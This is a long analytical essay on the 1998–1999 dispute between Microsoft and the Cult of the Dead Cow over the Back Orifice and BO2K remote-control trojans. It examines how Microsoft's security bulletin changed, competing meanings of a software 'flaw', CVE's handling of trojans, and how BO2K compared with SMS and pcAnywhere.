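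A week earlier, Omega had been more modest, telling Slashdot's readers that a person could sometimes operate Back Orifice across a firewall, "depending on the circumstances", but that the group had not designed it for that. In version 1.2 of its bulletin, Microsoft wrote that a "properly configured" firewall would defeat an attack. That change left the two sides with almost the same position on firewalls, and a properly configured firewall did protect a well-run office.

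Microsoft advised companies and internet providers to put proxy servers or firewalls between themselves and the internet, but it had no equivalent advice for home users. If a home user's provider did not filter their traffic, an attacker could reach their computer as soon as it went online. cDc argued that large providers could not reasonably do this filtering.

For those users, the first condition in Microsoft's chain was the main one, because whoever got Back Orifice onto a home computer could usually find it and connect to it. The UC Davis entry on Back Orifice lists far fewer conditions: "if you are connected to the network and can install programs, you are vulnerable."

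### An illustration of scale

In the first version of the bulletin, Microsoft wrote that Back Orifice was unlikely to threaten "the vast majority" of Windows 95 and 98 users. That can be true even if many people are harmed. The following figures are invented because nobody measured the real ones.

Suppose that 50 million people use Windows 95 or 98 and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being tricked into running Back Orifice in a given year. Suppose also that an attacker can find 90 percent of the infected computers and connect to 80 percent of those. The expected number of people under somebody else's control is:

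```
50,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36,000
```

More than 99.9 percent of users are untouched, so Microsoft's sentence holds, and 36,000 people still have a stranger reading their files. If the address and the connection had been serious obstacles, which stopped nine attackers out of ten each, the result would be very different:

```
50,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 500
```

In this example, the disagreement over the last two conditions therefore changes the result more than seventyfold, even though the share of gullible users is the same in both cases.

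An attacker who doesn't care whose computer he infects can also succeed by reaching many people, even if each of them can reasonably think the danger is small. If one person in a thousand will run a doctored game, and the attacker gets it to 5,000 people, the chance that at least one of them runs it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent.

The multiplication treats each person's risk as separate. Real infections would have been clustered, because one popular file could infect hundreds of people in a week and then disappear, so the total would vary far more from year to year than the average suggests. The result also doesn't show who was to blame, since it would be the same for any widely used system that lets its owners run what they like. Microsoft could fairly reply that the solution is to make people harder to trick.

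### What Microsoft changed in eight days

The 4 August wording comes only from Microsoft's opponents, who quoted it in pieces with some gaps. They seem to have copied it accurately, since several passages reappear almost word for word in version 1.2.

| Subject | 4 August, as cDc quoted it | Version 1.2, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | The program "does not compromise the security of a Windows network" | Claim gone; the program "could introduce security vulnerabilities" where a user installs it |
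| The program's powers | Only the rights and privileges of the user | Not mentioned |
| People at little risk | The "vast majority" of Windows 95 and 98 users, especially careful ones | Users who follow safe practices |
| Safe configurations | No outside connection, a changing address, or a firewall or proxy server | List gone; the advice on firewalls remains |
| Windows 95 and 98 | Their security features "in general" allow safe use | Neither is "designed to be resistant to all forms and intensities of attacks" |
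| Conclusion | No security issue in Windows | No security issue in Windows |

Microsoft would have had trouble defending the claim about networks. cDc asked where the company had found its definition of "compromise the security", and David Bovee, the engineer ESJ interviewed that autumn, explained how an attacker could use passwords from a Windows 95 machine against an office's NT network. Microsoft nevertheless kept the neighbouring statement that NT customers were "not threatened in any way", because the program did not run on NT. That was true of each NT machine, but a company whose clerks logged on to NT from Windows 95 was still threatened.

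Microsoft's list of safe configurations had similar problems. It included computers with no outside connection, but cDc pointed out that a nosy colleague or an employer could still use Back Orifice inside the office. Microsoft seems to have known this, because it told companies in the same text to watch their networks for insider attacks. By 12 August it had dropped the assurance about changing addresses, but it kept the condition that the attacker must know the address.

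In context, the new sentence about resistance to attack means that Microsoft had chosen to give its consumer systems less protection. Read by itself it is no admission, since no operating system resists "all forms and intensities of attacks". But it comes just after Microsoft's description of Windows 95 and 98 as a balance of security, ease of use and "freedom of choice", and just before the advice that customers who need more security consider NT Server. On 4 August the company had mostly argued that there was little to worry about. By 12 August it was also arguing that the limits of Windows 95 and 98 were a reasonable choice, which is a more serious defence and one that a critic can examine. That defence also makes Microsoft's conclusion harder to sustain, since a program that demonstrates the effects of a design decision does expose something, whether or not one calls it a "security issue".

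Microsoft's list of revisions does not indicate that it withdrew any claim. The entry for 7 August records "minor changes and additional links", and the one for 12 August records more information on Windows 95 and 98. cDc last edited its rebuttal on 10 August, so Microsoft could have read it before finishing version 1.2. Both documents contain the phrase "properly configured firewall", but it is too common to prove that Microsoft did.

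### The wrong date and the "Critical" label

Every known version of the bulletin gives 21 July as the release date of Back Orifice, but that was the date of the press release in which the Cult of the Dead Cow wrote only that it "will release" the program. Microsoft did not correct the date in either revision, and the following summer it was still writing of a release in July 1998. The mistake made Microsoft's reply look two weeks late, although it came within a day of the program becoming available for download.

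The surviving copy is headed "Microsoft Security Bulletin MS98-010 - Critical", although its text denies any security problem. Microsoft almost certainly added the word "Critical" years later. According to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Introduces Security Bulletin Severity Rating System* (2001), the company began rating its bulletins in October 2001 and said it would rate each new one "from this point forward". Microsoft's *Security Headlines Archive* (2001) also has an entry from that November announcing that bulletins had begun to include ratings.

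The copy of MS98-011 that Microsoft e-mailed in August 1998 has no rating in its title, but the copy on its later TechNet site is headed "MS98-011 - Critical". Neither copy lists the added rating as a revision, and neither does the revision list of MS98-010.

Microsoft probably gave the "critical" label to old bulletins in bulk, without judging each one. When it introduced the ratings in autumn 2001, it said that only five of its roughly 100 bulletins from 2000 would have counted as critical. By that standard, a bulletin with no patch and, according to Microsoft, no flaw would hardly have qualified. The surviving page of MS98-010 dates from April 2014, so Microsoft added the label sometime between those dates.

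### Culp's e-mail and the telephone call

Scott Culp e-mailed cDc on 4 August, the day of the bulletin, asking to discuss "the security vulnerabilities you believe it exploits". The e-mail is time-stamped 11:41 a.m. It does not contradict the bulletin, because by writing "you believe" Culp did not concede that there were any vulnerabilities. But it shows that Microsoft was still asking what the group had found on the same day it told the public that there were no vulnerabilities.

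Only cDc has described the telephone call that followed. It said Culp wanted to hear about every vulnerability the group knew of. According to cDc, Microsoft issued a statement later that day claiming that it had tried to contact the group and had received no answer. If the call took place, that statement was false. But cDc also overstated its complaint, because it accused Microsoft of falsely claiming to have tried to contact it and then printed Culp's e-mail, which was such an attempt. Its stronger complaint was that it had heard from no one at Microsoft in the preceding weeks, when it issued two press releases and spent three days at DEF CON.

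If Culp did agree on the telephone that the biggest vulnerability was Windows 95 and 98 themselves, he may have meant less by it than cDc supposed. He managed security for NT Server, and he could have agreed that Windows 95 and 98 were less secure than NT without thinking that Back Orifice had revealed a flaw. A week later, Microsoft publicly advised customers who needed more security to consider his product.

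### Reid's three positions

Reid later told FRONTLINE that Microsoft had changed its position twice. By his account, the company first said that Back Orifice was not an issue and that people should ignore it. Two or three days later, it called the program a malicious tool that could only "wreak havoc". Within another week, it said the program exposed no holes in Windows and was "a safe and innocuous administration tool in the hands of a professional".

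Some evidence from the time supports the first two positions. On 6 August the Cult of the Dead Cow complained that Microsoft had gone within days from calling the program useless to calling it "a dangerous weapon". In its rebuttal the group also mentioned press statements in which Microsoft called it irresponsible and compared Back Orifice to Satan, probably meaning SATAN, a network-scanning program from 1995 that had caused a similar row. But this evidence comes from Reid's own group, which did not reproduce the press statements. In the 6 August complaint, the group also wrote that Microsoft was privately asking for its help to patch up the mess, probably referring to Culp's e-mail and the telephone call.

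The third position does not match the documents. On 4 August, at the start of the affair, Microsoft denied that the program exposed any security issue, and it kept the denial through every known revision. Version 1.2 does not endorse Back Orifice as safe in professional hands. Microsoft told customers to install remote-control programs with caution and to prefer commercial ones. Reid may have been remembering that general advice, or a spoken statement with no surviving record.

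A program can be dangerous without revealing a flaw in Windows, so Microsoft did not necessarily reverse itself if it called Back Orifice dangerous in the same week that it denied any flaw. The documents do show that its reasons changed. Between 4 and 12 August, Microsoft withdrew several assurances about how safe its customers were and began to defend the design of Windows 95 and 98 as a deliberate compromise.

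## Whether the missing protection was a flaw

Microsoft's new defence did not settle whether Windows was flawed, because a deliberate compromise can still be a bad one. Part of the difficulty is that people arguing about Back Orifice meant at least four different things by a flaw and seldom said which.

### Four meanings of "flaw"

A coding error makes software do something its programmers did not intend. The buffer overflow in NetMeeting and the fault in Outlook's handling of long file names were both coding errors. Back Orifice needed no such error, so none of the Windows features it relied on counts as one.

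A weak design works as its makers intended, but the plan itself was bad. The password store is the clearest example. Windows had to be able to recover the passwords it saved, but Microsoft did not have to let every program request them. Windows also gave programs a documented way to stay off the Ctrl-Alt-Delete list, which was reasonable for background parts of Windows but much less reasonable for a new program that had come hidden in a game. Letting programs share folders without the hand icon that normally marks them as shared was another weak design.

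Windows 95 and 98 had no way to limit what a running program could do to the disk, the registry or other programs. This protection was missing rather than badly designed. Back Orifice relied on its absence when it copied itself into the system folder, added its registry entry and stopped other programs. The Cult of the Dead Cow seems to have had this missing protection in mind when it wrote that careful habits could not make up for the "security bugs and lack of functionality" in Windows.

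People also blame a product for the harmful use of a feature that works well. The Windows functions for starting a program with the computer, copying the screen, reading the keyboard and sending files are features of this kind. Microsoft treated Back Orifice entirely as a misuse of such features.

Most of the program's commands misused a working feature and also relied on a missing protection. An attacker could delete a victim's letters, for example, because Windows had no way to stop a program from deleting them. Microsoft was right that this was misuse, but cDc was also right that the protection was missing. To call that a flaw, cDc also had to show that Microsoft could reasonably have supplied the protection, which the group mostly asserted rather than argued.

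### Schneier's argument about privileges

In the August 1999 issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, founder of the security company Counterpane, argued that the missing protection was a flaw. Schneier (1999) was discussing the new version of Back Orifice, but his main point concerned Windows 95 and 98, where any program that ran could do anything because there were no accounts with fewer privileges. On Unix, a family of operating systems common on servers and in universities, an attacker would first have to gain the privileges of root, the account with full control.

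Schneier argued that Microsoft had assumed anyone who could run a program could also reformat the hard drive. He allowed that this might once have made sense. When computers stood alone, a person who could run a program on one had physical access to it and could have done as much damage by hand. On the internet, he wrote, the assumption was "absurd". This is a good argument because it does not depend on Microsoft having broken a promise. A design can become bad when its maker keeps it after the conditions that justified it have changed, and Microsoft was by then urging the owners of these machines to go online.

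Schneier was nearly as critical of Windows NT. It had file permissions and accounts with limited privileges, but Microsoft shipped it in an insecure state, and an administrator had to make more than 300 checks and changes to secure it. Schneier said that Microsoft admitted this, but he gave no source for the figure. The figure is also a poor measure of the danger from trojans, since a list that long must cover many other dangers. His more important point was that Microsoft assumed most users would have administrator access to their own desktop machines. A trojan run by such a user also has administrator access and can undo any of the 300 changes that stands in its way.

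Schneier did not excuse cDc, and expected "lots of unethical people" to use its program. He also agreed with Microsoft about installation, writing that the victim had to commit "a security faux pas" before Back Orifice could do anything. But he did not think this was hard to arrange, or that it excused Windows for what happened next.

### The reply that every system can have a trojan

A good reply to Schneier is that someone could write Back Orifice for any operating system. Every system runs programs on its users' behalf, and none can tell whether it is the user or a stranger who wants a file deleted. cDc could have written a version that controlled Unix machines, though UC Davis listed Unix only as a system from which an attacker could send commands.

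Unix had trojans too. CVE's *PROPOSAL* (1999), submitted in August to the board that votes on entries in the CVE register, included an entry for software that somebody had replaced with a trojan on its download site. It gave TCP Wrappers and wuftpd as examples. Both were Unix programs, and TCP Wrappers was a security tool. An administrator who followed Microsoft's advice to take software only from its proper source would still have installed the altered copy. He would probably have done so as root, so the privileges that Schneier praised would have given no protection.

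Aleph One, who moderated the Bugtraq security mailing list, took a similar view in *BO2K* (1999). He told readers that Back Orifice was not a new threat, "just an increased one", and that anyone who took precautions against trojans in general should be safe. He added that, as in the previous year, this would be the list's only message about the program, although the list had carried at least two others in 1998.

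In ITPro Today's *Back Orifice 2000* (1999), a Windows NT commentator conceded after a week's thought that cDc was "somewhat correct" about NT's security, but admitted not knowing how Microsoft could change NT to make such programs ineffective. The commentator guessed that Unix would be a good model and named one feature, an option to build the core of the system so that no user, not even root, could take ownership of a running process. That would not have stopped a trojan that a user starts herself, because the trojan runs as a new process and does not need to take over another.

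The reply is correct that no maker can rule out trojans, but it leaves open whether a trojan does the same damage on every system.

### One trojan on three systems

Suppose Anna receives a game with a remote-control trojan hidden inside, in versions for Windows 98, NT and Unix. When she runs the game on any of these systems, the trojan starts with her privileges. On NT, she has administrator access to her own machine, as Schneier said most users did. On Unix, she has an ordinary account, and someone else manages the root account.

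| What the trojan tries to do | Windows 98 | NT, Anna an administrator | Unix, Anna an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, change or delete Anna's files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record what she types and copy her screen | Yes | Yes | Usually, within her own session |
| Wait for commands on port 31337 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start again by itself | When the computer starts | When the computer starts | When Anna logs in, or at set times |
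| Read other users' private files | Yes | Yes, after changing the permissions | No |
| Replace parts of the operating system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable the tools that could find it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Erase the whole disk | Yes | Yes | No |

Schneier's contrast between Windows 98 and Unix holds for the last four rows. In the first four, Unix stops very little. For instance, it reserves ports below 1024 for root, but Back Orifice's usual port is far above that. Someone could therefore have written a working Back Orifice that ran from an ordinary Unix account, with most of the commands that frightened people in 1998.

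The two Windows columns are nearly identical, although NT had mechanisms that could have made them differ. Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, an article from about 2008, also says that running NT 4.0 as an administrator "effectively downgraded" its separation of programs to the level of Windows 98. If Anna's employer had given her a limited account, her column would have looked more like the Unix one, provided somebody had also set sensible permissions on the system's files and registry. Setting those permissions was not trivial. CVE's *Vote details for older clusters related to content decisions* (2000) includes six entries about NT registry keys with "inappropriate" permissions or values, and one board member, Northcutt, wanted all six rewritten to name the keys and define "inappropriate".

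The "No" in the Unix column also assumes that the trojan finds no coding error to exploit. CVE's *Vote details for remaining older clusters* (2000) included two errors that would have worked, a buffer overflow in a backup program on Digital Unix and a fault in Perl on Linux. Each let an ordinary user become root. This is why Schneier said that the attacker would "first" have to get root privileges, not that this was impossible. The extra step is still useful, because an attacker must find a suitable error on that particular machine and an administrator can remove the error with a patch.

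The value of the limits depends on who shares the computer. Suppose 200 students have accounts on one university Unix machine and one of them runs the trojan. It can reach that student's files, but not those in the other 199 accounts unless their owners have left them open to everyone. If the same students take turns at a Windows 98 machine in the library, the trojan can read whatever any of them has saved there and record the passwords of everyone who uses the machine afterwards. The Unix administrator also has an account that the trojan doesn't control, and can use it to find and remove the trojan. Windows 98 has no such account, so the safest remedy is to erase the disk and reinstall the system.

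### What limited accounts leave exposed

Most buyers of Windows 98 did not share a machine with many strangers. A home computer often had one user, who cared about her own letters, accounts and photographs, all of which are in the first row of the table. Anna can reinstall Windows from its disc, but she can't recover her thesis that way. An account that protects only Windows would leave her files exposed to any program she runs.

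Even if Windows 98 had offered a separate privileged account, a home user would have had to be her own administrator and type its password whenever she installed software that asked for it. Attackers sometimes hid Back Orifice inside software installers, so some victims would have given the trojan full privileges themselves. Microsoft could have made this point in 1998, and it would have been a better defence of Windows 98 than the one it published.

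Windows 98 lacked limited accounts, which would have helped families and offices contain a trojan. Many victims ran a game or a false cure, and many such programs don't need access to the system folder. A limited account would have kept those infections shallow enough for antivirus software to find. But it would not have kept the trojan away from the files of the person it deceived, so Schneier's comparison with Unix supports a smaller claim than "any program can do anything" suggests.

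### Restricting the program instead of the person

The Cult of the Dead Cow proposed that Windows should monitor and block a program's access to the disk and the registry, a step further than Unix went. On Unix, a program has the same limits as the person who runs it, but the proposal would give each program its own. Anna could open all her letters with her word processor, while the game she had just downloaded could open only its own folder. This would protect her files, which limited accounts leave exposed. The group wanted to prevent accidental damage by badly written programs as well as malicious damage.

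The proposal would have worked fairly well against Back Orifice. If Windows had kept the server out of the system folder and the registry, the program would have stopped for good when Anna switched off her computer. Until then, it could still have recorded her typing, copied her screen and sent both over the network, because the proposal covered only the disk and the registry. The group's claim that under such a system "there is no damage it can do" was therefore too strong. A fuller proposal would also have had to cover the keyboard, the screen, the network and the calls that recover stored passwords.

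If Windows had restricted each program's access, someone would have had to decide what each program was allowed to do. A game needs little access, but a backup program has to read every file and an installer has to write to the registry. If Windows had asked the user each time, an attacker who had persuaded the user to run a trojan could sometimes have persuaded them to grant it access too, by giving a plausible reason for the request. The restrictions would have helped most with programs that had no good reason to ask for much access.

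cDc's proposal would also have shifted some of the responsibility for security from Anna to Microsoft and software companies. Microsoft's advice left Anna to decide, before she ran a program, whether its author was trustworthy. She could not tell this by looking at the file, and on Windows 98 one mistake exposed the whole machine. Under the proposal, Microsoft would have had to build the restrictions and choose sensible defaults, and software companies would have had to rewrite programs that relied on being able to write anywhere. Anna would still have had to make smaller and easier decisions, such as whether a card game should be able to read her letters, and a wrong answer would have done less damage. But some of her older programs would have stopped working, and she would have had to answer questions on her screen. The group did not discuss these drawbacks.

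Restricting what a program could do was not a far-fetched idea, since web browsers of the time already ran small Java programs with no access to the disk. But ordinary desktop programs had been written over many years on the assumption that they could do anything. Restricting them was a much larger job, and it would be harsh to call Windows 98 defective because Microsoft had not done it. The lack of limited accounts is harder to excuse, because Microsoft already sold them in NT and had decided not to give them to home users.

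### CAN-1999-0660

People who keep lists of vulnerabilities had to decide whether trojans belonged on them. On 4 August 1999, exactly a year after Microsoft's bulletin, CVE's editors asked their board to vote on CAN-1999-0660, the candidate entry for an installed trojan, which UC Davis later cited. Members could accept the entry, ask for changes, or reject it as "not a vulnerability".

The entry stayed undecided for years. Knudsen reported that by February 2002 only four members had voted to accept it. CVE eventually rejected it because, according to *CVE-1999-0660 Detail* (1999), the record in the American government's vulnerability database, NVD, the entry was not about "any specific product, protocol, or design". NVD classes an installed trojan as a configuration issue, not a software flaw, and scores its severity at zero, but warns that this does not make it unimportant. The record is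 nominally dated 1999, but the rejection came later, apparently between 2002 and 1 August 2008. OpenCVE's *CVE-1999-0660* (1999), a copy of the record last updated on that later date, already includes the rejection.

This did not quite settle the question in Microsoft's favor, because nobody had asked the board whether Windows 95 was at fault for letting any program collect a user's passwords. An entry on that question would have named a product, and the board already had a similar one, CAN-1999-0387. It concerned an old method of storing network passwords in Windows 95 and 98 that let attackers read them in plain text. By December 1999 the editors had attached a Microsoft bulletin, MS99-052, to it. Back Orifice probably used a different password store, since ESJ had found the passwords it collected in encrypted files. Still, the entry makes the group's complaint about clear text look less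 careless than it did in 1998, and the bulletin shows that Microsoft was willing to treat one way of keeping passwords on Windows 95 and 98 as its own fault.

CVE's board also disagreed about much simpler cases. It voted on 36 proposed entries, nearly all of which recorded only that some service, such as Telnet or FTP, was running on a computer. A member named Wall accepted 29 of them, rejected one and had no opinion on six. Northcutt rejected 35 and accepted only the "echo" service, because attackers often used it to overload networks. Wall apparently accepted anything that could help an attacker, while Northcutt required an actual flaw. Northcutt also rejected another entry, about web servers that list the contents of a folder, because he sometimes set up his own that way on purpose.

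### Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability

Scott Culp, who had written to cDc on the day of the bulletin, later drafted a definition of a vulnerability for Microsoft, which the company's blog post *What IS a security vulnerability, anyway?* quotes with approval. He defined it as a flaw that made it infeasible to stop an attacker from seizing privileges, controlling the system or compromising its data, "even when using the product properly". Under that condition, if running a stranger's file is not proper use, no trojan can reveal a vulnerability, whatever it does after it starts.

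Microsoft later rewrote the definition and explained it at more length. An older version of its *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, written after the release of Windows Vista, begins by excluding malware and passwords on sticky notes because they increase risk but are not weaknesses in a product. It then limits the term to weaknesses that the maker did not intend. In Microsoft's example, a company that chooses a cipher with a 40-bit key has not created a vulnerability, even if the protection is too weak for some purposes, but a company that chooses a 256-bit key and mistakenly discards half the bits has.

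The faulty product still has a 128-bit key, so an attacker must search 2¹²⁸ possible keys, compared with 2⁴⁰ for the product with no vulnerability. The product that fails Microsoft's test therefore has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible keys as the one that passes. Microsoft's definition measures how far a product departs from its maker's plan, but not how safe the plan was.

In another of Microsoft's examples, a weakness that lets an administrator change the permissions on any file is not a vulnerability, because administrators can already do that, but one that lets an unprivileged user do so is. Windows 95 and 98 had no unprivileged users, so a program running on them had almost no further privileges to gain. A system built with fewer limits can therefore have fewer vulnerabilities of this type. Microsoft's next test is whether the problem crosses a security boundary, a line that Microsoft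 promises the product will defend. This test gives the same result, because Windows 98 had no such line between a running program and the rest of the machine.

This makes sense for Microsoft's purpose. Its security staff needed to decide which reports called for an urgent patch, and an urgent patch cannot add a system of accounts to Windows 98. Microsoft called its definition of a vulnerability informal, said it was not a warranty, and acknowledged that it sometimes issued bulletins for problems outside it. A problem outside the definition can still be a flaw. Microsoft's definition excludes both weak design and the lack of a protection the maker never offered, and either can do more harm than a coding error.

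Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* has since replaced the company's own wording with that of the CVE rules, which define a vulnerability as "a weakness in the computational logic" of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Fixing one may mean removing a feature. The definition makes no exception for weaknesses the maker intended, so a critic could argue that the Windows 95 password store qualifies, though a running program's general freedom would still be hard to fit under it.

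### The first immutable law

Culp's most famous contribution was Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, which eWeek dates to 2000. Under the first law, a computer stops being yours once a "bad guy" manages to persuade you to run software he supplied, and this became the standard answer to complaints like cDc's. Culp presented the ten laws as real security problems that did not come from product flaws. He told readers not to wait for a patch, because neither Microsoft nor any other company could fix problems that "result from the way computers work".

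Culp was more candid in the law than Microsoft had been in its 1998 bulletin. His word "persuade" covers people who are tricked, without implying that they chose the result, and he did not suggest that only careless people were at risk. He also conceded what cDc had been trying to publicise, that one bad program was enough to lose control of a Windows machine. But he attributed this to computers in general, and the comparison of Anna's three systems shows that he was only partly right. Some of a trojan's power does come from the way computers work, because a program that runs for Anna can use whatever Anna can use, and the rest came from the way Windows 98 worked.

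Culp's own list makes this distinction. His first law covers a bad guy who persuades you to run his program, and his second covers one who can alter the operating system. On Unix, the author of a trojan running in Anna's account still needs root before he can alter the operating system. On Windows 98, he can alter it as soon as she runs the trojan. The sixth law, as Microsoft's *Challenging the 10 Immutable Laws of Security* reproduces it, is that a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy, and on Windows 98 every program Anna ran was in effect an administrator.

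Microsoft's blog post *Living in an unsafe world* praised the first immutable law but objected that it might not be wholly true of a malicious program running under a limited account. Microsoft changed the law in the second edition, *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)*, which says that the computer of someone who runs a bad guy's program is "not solely" hers anymore. That is about right for Anna's account on Unix but too mild for her Windows 98 machine.

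## Back Orifice 2000 and Microsoft's own remote-control tool

The dispute had started again about a year before Culp's laws appeared. On 10 July 1999, at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas, the Cult of the Dead Cow (cDc) released Back Orifice 2000 (BO2K), which ran on Windows NT as well as Windows 95 and 98. Microsoft could no longer tell its business customers, as it had in its 1998 bulletin, that the program did not run on their machines. In 1998 it had mostly argued that victims installed the program themselves, but now it concentrated on what cDc must have intended.

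### What changed in the program

DilDog wrote BO2K with advice from Sir Dystic. Cult of the Dead Cow published the source code under the GNU licence, which lets anyone change a program and pass it on. The group's press release presented BO2K as a professional product. DilDog argued that Unix administrators had been able to log in to their machines remotely for decades and that Windows needed something similar.

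The new version also had stronger encryption. According to the antivirus company F-Secure, whoever set up the server could choose between a simple XOR method and Triple-DES, a cipher with far too many keys for an eavesdropper to try one by one. The stronger encryption removed one objection to using the first version as an administrator's tool, because strangers on the network could no longer work out a password in seconds. It also made the traffic harder for defenders to recognise, since they had used the weak keys to identify it. American law restricted the export of Triple-DES, so ITPro Today warned readers who had a copy of BO2K not to put it online or e-mail it abroad.

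BO2K was also better at hiding and harder to remove. F-Secure found that on NT it could keep changing its process ID and could start a second copy of itself that kept running if somebody stopped the first. It padded its file name with so many spaces that Windows refused to delete the file. ITPro Today's *BO2K Command Usage* (1999) lists a command that copied the scrambled passwords from NT's account database, so an attacker could try to crack them elsewhere. However, F-Secure reported that the American version sometimes failed to install on NT.

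### Garms's case against it

Microsoft (1999) published its interview with Jason Garms two days before the release. Garms admitted that the company had been unable to get an early copy. cDc was not giving any out. Vranesevich (1999) reported in *Does The Dead Cow Stink* that when Internet Security Systems asked for one, cDc offered it in exchange for a million dollars and a monster truck.

Garms therefore had to guess about NT. He suspected that only administrators could install BO2K there, but said Microsoft had not verified this. F-Secure's later findings make it plausible for a hidden installation, because the server copied itself into NT's system folder and changed registry settings for the whole machine. An administrator can block ordinary users from changing either. But the restriction would have helped only companies whose staff did not work as administrators, and Schneier complained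 that Microsoft assumed most staff did. F-Secure also found that the server installed itself only if someone had configured it to, so a clerk with a limited account could perhaps still have run it until she logged off.

After answering "Absolutely not" to the question about a flaw in Windows, Garms added, "The flaw is actually Back Orifice itself." "Flaw" is an odd word here, since BO2K did what its developers wanted. He seems to have meant that the harm came from the program and the people who wrote it. He also pointed out that the same kind of program existed for other systems.

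Garms argued that BO2K was malicious because it installed itself without asking or warning anyone, and because it hid. He conceded that an attacker's powers over the victim's machine were "little different from what legitimate remote-control software can do", but said the only explanation for hiding was an intent to harm users. Microsoft made the same argument in its notice on BO2K. Schulte (1999), in *PR from MS about BO2K*, copied the notice's main sentences to the Bugtraq mailing list on the day of the release. Microsoft granted that remote-control software was not malicious in itself, but wrote that BO2K's stealth had "no purpose other than to make it difficult to detect".

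In the interview where Garms had called BO2K a tool with no legitimate purpose, he also said that Microsoft would not know exactly what it did until it came out. He was judging by the first version and cDc's advertising, which was reasonable for a warning to customers. But his argument depended on the claim that no honest program would hide from the person at the keyboard, and cDc found an honest program in Microsoft's catalogue that did.

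### The challenge to recall SMS

Systems Management Server (SMS) was Microsoft's software for managing a company's computers from one place. Microsoft sold it as part of BackOffice, the package whose name Back Orifice mocks. On 19 July, in *Don't Worry Windows Users, Everything Will BO2K*, Cult of the Dead Cow challenged Microsoft to recall every copy of SMS and asked antivirus companies to flag its files. The group argued that if stealth made BO2K malicious, then SMS was malicious too.

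The group supported this with two passages from Microsoft, which it quoted accurately. Microsoft's *Remote Diagnostics with Systems Management Server Version 2.0* (1999), published that February, called remote control possibly the most "dangerous" operation in SMS and acknowledged that an administrator could carry out a session without the user being aware of it. Microsoft allowed sessions with no visible or audible sign because some customers had asked for them, and it told administrators to consider company policy and local law. Five months later, Garms said that hiding had only one explanation, although Microsoft had already published customer requests as another.

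However, cDc stopped quoting just before Microsoft's explanation of how to prevent unannounced sessions. An SMS administrator could require the person at the computer to agree before any remote tool started. If a computer belonged to two SMS sites with different rules, the software normally applied the stricter one. On NT machines, only people on a list of permitted viewers could connect, and a log recorded who did. Microsoft's help pages for the feature, *Remote Tools*, add that the part of SMS that made a computer controllable was off until an administrator turned it on.

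The administrator controlled most of these safeguards and could lock the settings so that employees couldn't change them. The list of permitted viewers did not protect Windows 95 and 98 machines. If an employee on one of those machines stopped the remote-control program, SMS would try to restart it, which is not so different from BO2K's second copy. Microsoft had a reasonable case for not always asking permission, since a company might keep its servers in a locked closet with nobody there to click "yes".

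cDc said that BO2K's own stealth was an option and was off by default. F-Secure's description supports this, because concealment was one of the settings in BO2K's configuration program. But the default gave victims little protection. In most software, the person who benefits from a safe default is the one who chooses the settings. With BO2K, an attacker chose the settings before sending the server out, and the victim never saw them.

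The comparison with SMS also left out how the programs reached a computer. McMillen asked in *Back Orifice 2000 Overview* why an administration tool would need stealth installation, and cDc had justified only stealth during a session. Vranesevich pointed to add-ons that hid the server inside other software or sent out an infected machine's address by e-mail or chat. An annotator of his article replied that SMS did the same, but none of the SMS Remote Tools did. An administrator opened them from a list of the company's own computers, so the machines had no need to announce their addresses.

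### Three tools side by side

The table adds pcAnywhere, a commercial remote-control program from Symantec. Its entries come from guides to versions later than 1999.

| | BO2K | SMS 2.0 | pcAnywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, keyboard and mouse | Copies the screen; a plug-in can take live control | Live control | Live control |
| Copy files, run programs, restart | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits set on the controlled computer |
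| Record typing, list passwords, use the camera | Yes | Not among its Remote Tools | Not among its advertised uses |
| Concealment | Off by default; once on, hides the program and resists removal | Administrator can remove every sign of a session | An icon shows that the computer is waiting for a connection |
| Who installs it | Anyone who can get the file run | The organisation's administrator | Whoever sets up the computer, since both ends must run it |
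| Who consents | Nobody has to | The organisation, and the user if the administrator requires it | Whoever sets up the controlled computer decides who may connect |

The programs hardly differ in the first two rows. They do differ in the third, but an employer who wanted to watch staff secretly might also want to record what they typed. The clearest differences are in the last three rows.

pcAnywhere comes out best, although Symantec's guide suggests that it had been less safe before. Symantec listed as a new feature that a computer accepting connections now had to have a password, so earlier versions had evidently let people do without one. Anyone who found such a computer could have controlled it as easily as one infected by a careless Back Orifice user. Symantec also added a tool that searched a company's network for unsecured copies of pcAnywhere and for other popular remote-access products.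 Administrators would hardly have needed it if they had always known what their colleagues had installed.

Symantec could still point to the choices it gave the person being controlled. A later version offered a prompt when someone tried to connect, with ten seconds to respond by default.

Schneier first wrote that the difference between Back Orifice and the commercial tools was "primarily marketing spin". He said people distrusted Back Orifice because hackers had written it and because they heard more about its malicious uses, and he called pcAnywhere "just as much an evil hacking tool". In the next paragraph he qualified this, writing that Back Orifice could do more subversive things, such as restarting the computer, showing messages, switching on the microphone or camera, and capturing passwords. It was also designed to hide from the computer's owner. SMS and other tools had stealth modes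 too, he wrote, but Back Orifice was "just better at it".

Some of Schneier's examples don't set BO2K apart, because SMS and pcAnywhere could also restart a computer, and an SMS administrator could open a chat window on the user's screen. His other examples and his point about hiding are sound, but they describe a difference of degree. On his account, BO2K was a remote-control program that had some unusually intrusive functions and was unusually well hidden.

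The list of functions is a poor guide to whether a remote-control program is being abused. A technician might install BO2K on Anna's office computer, tell her about it, and connect only when she calls for help. An administrator might use the hidden mode of Microsoft's SMS to read her private letters, which is the abuse that people feared from Back Orifice. Whether a session is abusive depends on whether Anna knew of it and whether someone entitled to allow it had done so.

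In an office, the employer owns the computer and can agree to remote control of it, perhaps without asking Anna each time. At home, usually only the user can agree. cDc's comparison with SMS is therefore much stronger for companies than for the home users whom its 1998 program had threatened most.

The makers of a program decide how easily it hides, even though they can't control whether its users get consent. Concealment matters because people can't refuse a session they don't know about. Garms was right to pay attention to it, but wrong to treat it as proof of what the makers wanted, because Microsoft's own customers had asked for the same thing.

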